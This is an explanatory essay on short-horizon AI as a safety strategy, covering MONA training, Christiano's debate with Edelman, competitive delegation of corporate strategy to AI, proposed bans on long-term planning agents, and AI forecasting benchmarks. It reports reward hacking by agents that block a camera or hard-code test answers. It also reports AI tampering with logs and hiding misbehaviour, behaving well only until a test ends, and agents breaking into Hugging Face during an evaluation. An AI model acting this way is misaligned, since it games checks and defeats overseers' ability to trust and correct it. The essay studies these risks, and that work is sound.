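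In a game on a four-by-four grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box earned 1 point and each move lost 0.01, so in a game of at most 50 moves, a second box was always worth the extra moves. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent, which optimized over one step, did not.

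The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the behavior. This suggests that MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering how to cheat.

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming setting, some agents wrote code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, which becomes harder as systems grow more capable.

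### Where the foresight comes from

A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but the overseer judges what will help later. This is a small version of Barak and Edelman's division of labor. The AI proposes an action that people can evaluate now, and people decide whether it leads to an outcome they want.

The overseer's judgment has to be independent of the agent's results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome of a decision that a separate, fixed model made from the agent's summary. The reward hacking came back because the agent learned to write summaries that swayed that model. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

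In an interview with Daniel Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the method's developers, discussed how much depends on the overseer. Filan pointed out that a trivial test is still a correct test, so a grader that checked only correctness would give the agent no reason to avoid writing one. Lindner said the grader had probably also favored more thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a grader that checked correctness alone. He thought it was realistic to expect a slight preference for good work from human overseers, who can often tell that something looks odd without knowing what is wrong.

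Filan also described how partial foresight could be worse than none. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual corporate structure that will produce large profits through fraud. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profits has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees the fraud will refuse. But an overseer who correctly predicts the profits and misses the fraud may approve. This could happen if the decision rested on a prediction market on next year's profits, or with a board of directors. Short-horizon forecasting tools might make it more likely if they predicted a company's results without explaining them.

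MONA also lowers performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the drawback. Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and commentators found it strange but not foolish. Other moves by Go programs look bad at first but make sense after ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a model as strong as a good amateur and measuring how far the program surpassed that model.

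In theory, if the approval score is an expert's estimate of how well they would do from the next position onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always picks the action the expert would rate highest, which the expert may fail to do. Lindner made the same point about research, where he often recognizes a good proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

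How much we lose by keeping AI to short horizons depends largely on how well a person can recognize good moves. In Go, where the rules are fixed and a program can search far ahead, the loss could be large. It would be smaller in business and politics if Barak and Edelman are right that plans too complex for people to follow rarely work there.

The approval score also takes a lot of human work to produce. People can't evaluate millions of actions, so developers would probably train a model to imitate their judgments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the box-pushing game.

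| Training method | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an exact overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. With the learned overseer, the agent neither did the task nor cheated in about 88 percent of games, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and reported a single run. The results don't show whether longer training would have taught the agent to do the task or to cheat.

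Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they expect developers to detect and correct those systems' mistakes. A company that wants the most capable product therefore has little reason to use it yet.

### Using short-horizon AI for long-range goals

People would still want help with goals that take years. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI that cares only about the reward it gets for its next suggestion. Its user wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. If the user can recognize good next steps, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to that goal. The user gets a plan they couldn't have produced alone, from an AI that doesn't care how the plan turns out.

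Edelman was less sure that such a system counts as short-horizon. When a commenter described an agent rewarded for the predicted long-term consequences of its actions, he called it a possible middle ground but thought it closer to a long-term agent. The difference seems to be that Carlsmith's AI would take the approval if it could earn it without producing the result, while a long-horizon AI would still pursue the billion dollars.

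Carlsmith also expects developers to have reasons for giving AI longer-term concerns. Companies want to be profitable next year as well as this week. Safety training also creates some pressure toward longer-term concerns, because developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade. A system that didn't care what happened after its task might poison a water supply if that helped it finish. People could guard against this by checking the long-term effects of its work themselves, but they would have to foresee the problem.

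### From short-term training to long-term goals

In the discussion of the 2022 essay, Christiano argued that developers might produce long-horizon AI without intending to and described two ways it could happen.

Suppose a company is training an AI to write software and has to choose what kind of feedback to give it. With process-based feedback, people read the code, ask the AI to explain it, and score it before anyone runs it. With outcome-based feedback, the company runs the code and measures what happens in the first hour. MONA is close to the process-based approach, and *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an online essay, now treats MONA as another name for it. Christiano expected outcome-based feedback to produce better software, especially once the AI was more skilled than the people reading its code.

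Outcome-based feedback also rewards code that only appears to work. An AI could hide errors, alter logs or fake user reports. The company might discover this months later and train the AI not to do it again. Christiano pointed out that the AI could learn from this not to tamper with the measurements, or it could learn not to tamper in ways that people will discover later. An AI that learned the second lesson would have to think about events long after its task had ended.

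He described a group of systems in which 5 percent have long-term goals and 95 percent have short-term ones. The short-term systems take every chance to tamper, so late corrections remove them. If each round removed 30 percent of the short-term systems and none of the others, the long-term systems would make up about 65 percent of those left after ten rounds. Honest systems, which the example leaves out, would survive too. But the company couldn't tell them apart from the long-term systems by their behavior, because both would have clean records.

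Christiano's other route to long-term goals doesn't depend on anyone discovering tampering. Suppose a system happens to have a long-term goal partway through training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to score well, because training would change its goal if it scored poorly. Nearly any long-term goal would give it a reason to score well, but few short-term goals would, apart from the goal of scoring well itself. Training could therefore favor long-term goals even if it scored only short tasks.

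In 2022 Christiano estimated a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time, though he called this a wild guess. He estimated a 25 percent chance that the other route would become a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve. Both estimates cover only problems that arose soon enough to matter.

Edelman doubted that tampering would go so far, because companies would have to ignore a known danger and even a very capable AI would find it hard to hide every trace. He compared a tampering AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies spend money to prevent because much of the harm falls on them. He conceded that Christiano's argument would be convincing if nearly all of the harm fell on other people. Christiano replied that any tampering common enough to hurt profits would also be easy to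 train away, so companies would have a quick fix that seemed to work. This is a strong reply because his scenario depends on companies using such fixes.

Edelman called the other route speculative but plausible. He expected a system with a suitable short-term goal to do better in training, because it can learn to score well over many attempts, while a system with a distant goal has to work out during each attempt why and how it should score well. Developers might also be able to discourage long-term goals directly if the part of a system that represents its goal is separate from the rest. He added that a single powerful system without long-term goals would refute Hypothesis 2, so the hypothesis requires deception to arise every time.

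This last point answers Hypothesis 2 but isn't enough to make the safety strategy work. People who use AI for defense need to know that their own systems have no long-term goals, and it doesn't help them much if some other system has none. Christiano similarly argued that even if deception were inconsistent, developers might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Farquhar and colleagues showed that agents will plan across the whole span that training rewards, but their language-model tasks had only two steps, and they didn't test whether an agent cared about anything after the task ended. Barak saw no very significant scheming in models by 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,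 reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The agents' desire for high scores fits a short goal horizon, since the scores were tied to the task at hand. It also shows that a narrow task doesn't by itself limit harm, because an agent may do a lot of damage in pursuit of a near-term result. But a system hiding a distant goal would also want high scores, so this motive doesn't rule out such a goal.

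### Joining short tasks together

A system can also behave as if it had a long-term goal even if no part of it has one. Suppose a company uses a simple program to run a language model in a loop. Each time, the program gives the model a file containing the goal "double our subscribers within a year", a list of the actions taken so far and the latest sales figures. The model suggests one action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the file.

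Each call to the model lasts a few minutes, and training may have rewarded only good answers to single requests. But the file stores the goal and the plan between calls. For a year, the combined system adjusts its prices, tries new advertisements and returns to unfinished projects. It has a long-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, because having one is the simplest explanation of its behavior.

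One of Carlsmith's reasons for pessimism about short-horizon AI is that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term one. Barak and Edelman's claims about training don't rule this out, because the long horizon comes from software that somebody adds after training. The company may also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. If it runs twenty such loops and keeps the three that gained the most subscribers after a year, it is selecting for year-long results, even though it never retrains the model.

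MONA would only partly help. A model trained this way would tend to suggest actions its overseers would have approved of, and it would not have learned to set up later rewards. But Lindner warned that a long series of steps can lead into situations people don't understand, even when each step looks only slightly odd. The overseers' judgments during training may be a poor guide in those situations.

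The company can limit the loop by deleting the file regularly, restricting what the program can do, or having a person approve the plan at fixed intervals. Reviewing every step is rarely practical. A loop that acts every ten minutes takes about 52,000 actions a year, and a manager who checked one in a hundred would still have to read more than 500.

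## Does competition reward handing strategy to AI?

People might prefer to keep strategy for themselves but hand it to AI because a rival has. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was responding to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which answer questions the way a route planner does while people approve and carry out every action. Branwen thought this would be a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who used agents would outcompete people who used tools. Agents don't have to wait for human approval, and they can learn more efficiently by choosing which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it is never worse than a tool.

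Barak has said he isn't defending the position Branwen attacked. He accepts that people will build useful agents and that humans need not be in every loop, and his proposal with Edelman allows short-horizon AI to act as well as advise. A version of Branwen's last point still applies to their proposal, because a long-horizon AI can also do short-horizon work. But if longer foresight adds little, as Barak and Edelman claim, then being able to plan further ahead gives the AI's owner almost no advantage.

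### Better, faster and cheaper decisions

Competition could push a firm to delegate because an AI chief executive makes better decisions, because it makes them faster, or because keeping a person in the loop costs too much.

Decision quality is a reason to hand strategy to AI only if long-horizon systems outperform people using short-horizon tools, but even a small advantage might be enough. A commenter on the 2022 essay imagined long-horizon systems that were only mildly stronger, with an advantage about equal to that from a 50 percent increase in computing power. The commenter thought nearly everyone might adopt them unless researchers, leaders and the public agreed that they were more dangerous and made short-horizon systems the norm.

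Market selection alone would take a long time to shift an industry to AI-led firms. If these firms start with 5 percent of sales and grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the others, they reach half of all sales after ln(19) / 0.02, or about 147 years. With a 10-point advantage, they take about 29 years. Imitation can be much quicker, because a board can copy a rival's methods within a year or two. The pressure to delegate therefore depends heavily on how much of an advantage boards think AI gives, and they may believe in an advantage long before anyone can measure it.

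Branwen's argument about speed relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, better software can at most double the system's speed.

This matters less for strategy, at least at first. Suppose a company takes 90 days to plan a change, carry it out and study the results, including 2 days for its chief executive to decide. Removing the chief executive shortens the cycle by about 2 percent. But if short-horizon AI cuts the other 88 days to 8, the cycle takes 10 days, and removing the chief executive allows 25 percent more cycles a year. As short-horizon tools improve, keeping a human strategist therefore slows a company down by a larger proportion. The effect is weaker where the delay comes from outside the company, as when customers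 take six months to respond to a new product.

Most of the cost of keeping a person in the loop comes from checking the AI's work, since even a well-paid chief executive's salary is a small part of a large company's budget. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, against the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and on how long feedback takes. In this model, when work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a firm can profit from using unverified AI output. Long-range strategy fits this description well because the most reliable way to check a strategy is to wait for its results.

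Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of qualified checkers to shrink. Junior employees learn judgment by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work trains fewer experts. Using a second AI to check the first can create false confidence if both miss the same errors.

A simple cost equation in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) shows how a firm could cut back on human review without ever deciding to abolish it:

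C = w_H·H + w_A·A + L

Here H is the amount of human review, A is the volume of work the AI handles, w_H and w_A are their prices, and L is the cost of delay. A firm that minimizes C cuts review of routine tasks first and then of less routine ones, and each cut looks reasonable. Meanwhile, the firm lets reviewers go and redesigns its procedures around the model, so returning to human review gets more expensive. The equation requires service to stay up to standard but has no separate term for the AI's mistakes, and adding one can change the outcome.

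### Two firms

Suppose two rival firms each choose between a human strategist who uses short-horizon AI and an AI chief executive. The numbers are invented and show one firm's yearly profit.

| This firm's choice | Rival is human-led | Rival is AI-led |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led | 10 | 6 |
| AI-led | 12 | 8 |

If the rival keeps a person in charge, this firm earns 12 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If the rival delegates, it earns 8 by delegating and 6 by not delegating. Delegating earns it 2 more either way. The rival faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had.

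When firms earn lower profits, some of the lost money may go to their customers. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had participants play firms that set prices in a repeated market. Some could hand pricing to a self-learning algorithm for a whole round of play, and others received its recommendations and could override them. Although the algorithm was capable of collusion, prices in both groups were lower than when participants set prices without it. Participants also delegated more when they could override the algorithm, which suggests that being able to step in may make people more willing to give up routine control.

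The two firms could do better if they dealt with each other year after year. Suppose each keeps a person in charge until the other delegates, and then delegates permanently. A firm that breaks this arrangement earns 12 in the first year and 8 in every later year, while a firm that keeps to it earns 10 every year. Keeping to it is worth at least as much if the firm values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's, and most firms do.

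The arrangement also requires each firm to notice what the other has done. If the rival takes k years to notice, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. If d is 0.9, the arrangement survives a delay of six years but not seven. A human chief executive who quietly follows an AI's plan could go undetected for that long, and with twenty firms instead of two, it is more likely that at least one will try this.

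Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds the same structure among individual users. Each saves effort by accepting AI output with little checking, but when most do, the standards of evidence everyone relies on get worse and the habit becomes hard to reverse. Hila proposes that institutions set norms that commit people to checking.

Some evidence suggests that delegation can help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioral experiments in which participants handed their decisions to agents with fixed rules. The results suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because participants can't change course mid-game out of anger or fear. An AI chief executive that could revise its own plan would not offer the same commitment as these narrowly limited agents.

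### Who pays when the AI fails

Now suppose an AI chief executive sometimes fails badly, and that its failures cost the delegating firm an expected F a year more than a human strategist's mistakes would. A firm that delegates earns 12 − F against a human-led rival and 8 − F against an AI-led one, compared with 10 and 6 if it keeps a person in charge. If F is greater than 2, keeping a person earns more in both cases. A 5 percent chance each year of a failure costing 50, for example, makes F equal to 2.5. Firms would then keep people in charge out of self-interest, without any agreement or law.

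*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) applies the same comparison to organizations in general, which assign each task to whichever worker costs less after adjusting for risk. In its model, both sides have the strongest incentive to improve when the contest is close. So human strategists who are nearly as good as an AI would have the most reason to learn new methods, which could help preserve parity.

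But F includes only the losses that the firm bears. If outsiders bear 40 percent of the damage in the example, F falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and delegation is again the better choice for the firm. Edelman and a critic disagreed about this share in the discussion of the 2022 essay. Edelman's comparison of a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee assumes that the employer bears much of the harm. He expected businesses to act once misalignment hurt their profits, and saw plenty of room for that to happen between laboratory demonstrations and a catastrophe.

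The critic expected society to bear most of the harm, as it does with carbon emissions. In the critic's scenario, AI systems commit something like accounting fraud, companies use a quick fix to train the behavior away, and regulators require everyone to adopt it. Reported failures decline, but some systems have only learned to hide their misbehavior. AI gradually takes over more of the economy until it can do catastrophic damage. Each company has done what was best for itself, much as individual patients and doctors do when they overuse antibiotics.

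Edelman and the critic are each right about some failures. Shareholders bear the losses from a disastrous merger, but a company's AI harms other people when it breaks into their computers. The critic's scenario also involves hidden failures, which Edelman's comparison doesn't address. A board responds to the losses it expects, so if failures stay hidden for years, it may put F near zero even when the firm will eventually bear the whole cost.

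Adding competitors can make the problem worse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers, who then have less money to spend on the firms' products. With N equal firms, each automates a share of its work equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k

up to a maximum of 1, where s is the saving in wages, ℓ is the revenue the whole industry loses, and k measures the difficulty of automating. If s is 3 and ℓ is 5, a monopolist loses more than it saves and doesn't automate. With five firms, each bears only 1 of the 5 it causes, so they all automate. The model is about jobs and not strategy, but the same dilution would occur if an AI-led firm's failures damaged trust in its whole industry.

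Liability law can make firms pay for more of the harm they cause, but only up to what they own. Suppose a company worth 100 has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing damage of 10,000. The expected harm is 10 a year, five times the amount that would deter delegation in the example. But the company can lose at most 100, so its own expected loss is only 0.1 a year. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms account for such extreme risks, and they expect a market for insuring the results of AI work. An insurer that could cover the full 10,000 would have to charge at least 10 a year on average, which would be enough to keep a person in charge. It would also have to estimate the risk of a kind of failure that may never have happened.

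Greater reliability weakens this brake. If the chance of the failure costing 50 falls from 5 to 3 percent, F falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and delegation pays. The firm's decision may be sensible, but it may also lose the people who could take over when the AI does fail. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) studies this process in an evolutionary model. If each generation of AI systems has a chance p of a serious failure, and M generations of AI pass during one human generation, the chance that people see at least one failure is

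1 − (1 − p)^M

Over 100 generations of AI, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent if each generation has a 1 percent chance of failing, but only about 10 percent if each has a 0.1 percent chance. When failures become rare enough, people who rely on AI do better than those who remain independent of it, and society loses some of its ability to penalize AI that doesn't comply, even if nobody decides to give up control.

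### From firms to governments

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the competitive argument from companies to economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, human influence shrinks even without a sudden takeover or AI disobeying its instructions.

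Companies with strict human oversight will probably be at a significant disadvantage. Investors can also expand an AI-run business by copying software, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but few comparable burdens apply to AI. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, which leaves firms with fewer capable humans when they decide whether to delegate to AI.

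Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to stop such a process through the state, because governments face the same pressure from rival governments, and AI companies can spend part of their profits on shaping law and public opinion. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI would also depend less on its citizens, as governments with large oil revenues often do now. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

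This is a problem for the safety strategy even if every system has only short-term goals, because the drift comes from what institutions reward. But the argument is conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a competitive disadvantage without estimating its size, and Barak and Edelman dispute how large it is for long-range decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted technical progress for granted. Progress has continued so far, so the step from capable AI to AI with authority over strategy is more doubtful.

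### Boards, courts and customers

Several things could slow the handover of strategy to AI. Barak and Edelman doubted that experienced boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive, given how much people argue about the performance of human ones. Branwen conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thought the pressure to adopt them would always exist.

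Directors are legally responsible for overseeing what their company does, which gives them a reason to keep people involved. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that this may not last. Once an autonomous system is better than human tax specialists, for example, directors could probably meet their duties without paying a person to check its work. But it is easier to show that an AI is better at tax, because a company can compare many returns with the rules and with later audits. Directors would find it much harder to show that an AI was the better strategist, so the legal reason to keep people involved should last longer for strategy than for most other work.

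Customer distrust of AI-led firms could have the same effect as a costly failure. If it reduced an AI-led firm's profits by more than 2 in the example, neither firm would delegate. But customers have to know who is making the decisions, and a firm can hide this by keeping a human chief executive while an AI sets the strategy.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction from economics to AI advice. A manager with formal authority has the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An AI adviser that selects the options and describes their advantages can have real authority even if a manager signs every decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the way companies now build and deploy agents can weaken the overseer's ability to judge the agents' work. A law requiring a human signature would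 therefore protect managers' formal authority but do little to protect their real authority.

### Banning long-term planning agents

A rule that prevented both firms from delegating would leave each with 10 instead of 8, so both have a reason to support one that works. The expected penalty deters a firm only if it exceeds the 2 the firm gains by cheating. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than 20, which is twice a human-led firm's yearly profit.

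In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed applying such a rule to developers, before any firm has a system to delegate to. The group, which includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, wants governments to prohibit sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report relevant work.

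Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the proposal in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time. Some of these systems would be harmless or even very good for people, but Cohen worries that nobody knows how to tell which ones are safe. A realistic test would give the system an actual chance to escape human control. A staged test works only until the system recognizes it, because the system would then have every reason to behave well until the test was over.

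A regulator would therefore have to recognize a dangerous agent before it existed. Cohen suggested the following steps:

1. List the capabilities that would allow a system to escape human control and take over infrastructure.
2. Estimate how much computing power, and what kind of training, it would take to produce them.
3. Prohibit developers from training long-term planners above that level.
4. Exempt smaller systems and those that purely imitate people, which Cohen expects to act no more competently than the people they imitate.

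He called computing power a crude measure and accepted that the rule would block some safe systems. He thought the rule should be relaxed once researchers know how to show that a long-term planner is safe.

The proposal would leave room for short-horizon AI. Cohen has designed one such agent, which works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might be able to predict how its advice would affect the outside world, but it would have no incentive to influence those effects. He acknowledged that the agent would be inconvenient for many commercial uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

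A training threshold would miss the subscriber-growth loop described earlier, in which a simple program gives a short-horizon model a year-long goal. The combined system might fit the definition of a long-term planning agent, but assembling it requires almost no additional training. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) similarly objects that training thresholds overlook agents that gain much of their ability from computation during use. It proposes regulating agents by how far they operate without human involvement. This would cover the loop, but it doesn't measure how far ahead an agent's goals extend, and it could miss an AI that controls a company's strategy through one recommendation a month.

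The think tank CFG urged countries at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to ban long-term planning agents until developers proved them safe, but no government appears to have done so. California's legislature passed a narrower bill that year, SB 1047, which dealt with AI that caused mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Cohen said the bill wasn't really about loss of control. He thought a full ban might not yet be politically feasible and suggested export controls on computing hardware and more openness about safety tests in the meantime.

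A national ban would also leave foreign competitors free to build the agents. Cohen proposed addressing this with verified treaties or restrictions on other countries' access to the necessary hardware. Military competition is the hardest case for either approach, because a government that falls behind may fear defeat more than a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects commanders to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper systems unless arms control prevents it. It argues that adequate human control is worth some loss of efficiency. Even a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons might not hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and warns that weaker states might find automation appealing as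 they fall behind.

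## Forecasting experiments

Forecasting is the most direct test of whether the advantage of greater intelligence fades over longer time horizons, because a forecaster commits to a number that anyone can check later. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this especially likely if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

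They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. This argument is similar to Barak and Edelman's case for parity.

### Scoring a forecast

Many forecasting studies use the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster says there is a 90 percent chance of an early election, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the election happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

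Suppose the true chance of the election was 70 percent. Over many such cases, the 90 percent forecast would average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while a forecast of 70 percent would average 0.21. In general, if the true chance is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the term p(1 − p), which is 0.21 here, because it comes from chance. Skill reduces only (f − p)², which is 0.04 for the overconfident forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor were in effect predicting that trained people had already made (f − p)² small.

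### ForecastBench

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Epoch AI notes that every question is about an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, so a model can't have read the answer in training. "Dataset" questions ask about published series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

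In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best models on a sample of 200 questions. A later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

Parity came slightly sooner. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions, 80.3 points to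 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it raised a serious objection in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the leaderboard compares new AI systems with an estimate of how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. The institute agrees that this estimate gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

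Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, so anyone can score fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 entrants as of August 11 and found none that reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and their scores may be similar partly because both used the same market information.

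### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI with people who answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026 it ran a tournament in which 173 AI bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers had built most of the bots, and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of a team of leading bots.

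The bot team scored −1.25 on a scale where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so they had closed most of the gap in under a year. The remaining difference could easily be luck. With the same amount of noise, a gap of 1.25 would need about 830 questions to reach statistical significance.

Nine of the ten human Pros individually beat every bot, and the Pro team did better on 64 percent of the questions. The bots nearly made up for this with larger margins on the questions they won. They did best on questions with numerical answers, though there were only 21 of those.

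People and bots compete in the same ranking in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that lasts about four months. Humans finished first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. During the summer cup, Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win at 15 percent, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Bots then took first, second and fifth place in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The developer of the winning bot had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

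This is weaker evidence than the spring comparison with the Pros. Cup entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and the spring cup had only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Betting profits are also weaker evidence. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But Alexander pointed out that a bot can search hundreds of markets for badly priced bets before anyone corrects the prices, so the profits depend on speed as well as accuracy.

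### The 2025 prediction so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed, but AI has caught up with the people they expected it not to outperform. The best evidence points to rough equality with top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. We will only learn whether people were near the limit of forecasting accuracy by seeing whether AI's scores level off or keep rising as AI improves. The word "meaningfully" in the prediction is also open to interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor said it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen.

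In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for film revenues. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign that forecasters are already near the limit. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately match teams to keep results uncertain, so sports are weak evidence about elections or wars. He gives about a 70 percent chance that AI will forecast far better than top humans.

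How well people forecast with AI matters more to the safety strategy than how well they forecast without it. None of these contests scored people with AI tools as a separate group. The human results may already include some AI help, since *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that top forecasters use AI to find information. Its author, who works with Preseen, says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He now asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

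Whether a person can improve an AI's forecast depends on the size of each one's errors and how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose a person and an AI typically miss the true probability by the same amount, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging their forecasts then reduces the avoidable part of the Brier score by 25 percent. If the AI's typical error falls to half the person's and the correlation stays the same, the best weight for the person's forecast is zero, so the person can do no better than copy the AI, as in chess.

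People are therefore most useful when their mistakes differ from the AI's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) suggests that they often will, because human errors vary from person to person while a model's errors are more systematic. In an extreme case, reported in *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a language model forecast the economy in the role of many different people. Its answers were nearly identical, with a spread about a hundredth of that among human forecasters, so asking the same model many times does not replace asking a person who thinks differently.

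### How far ahead anyone has tested AI

Few studies separate AI's results by how far ahead the forecasts look. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,367 events from prediction markets and had them update their forecasts as the events approached. Some models beat the market price at longer lead times, but the market did better close to the outcome. The models were slower than traders to take in new information, which matters most near the end. The study measured this pattern only over the short lives of these markets.

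*Prompting for Policy* compared its AI panel with human forecasters on longer-range forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. Their average errors were identical in seven of 16 comparisons. The largest gap in AI's favor was for economic growth two calendar years ahead, where the AI's average error was 0.60 percentage points and the humans' was 0.90. However, the comparison seems to use years the model could have read about in training, so this gap may not show that AI is better at long-range forecasting.

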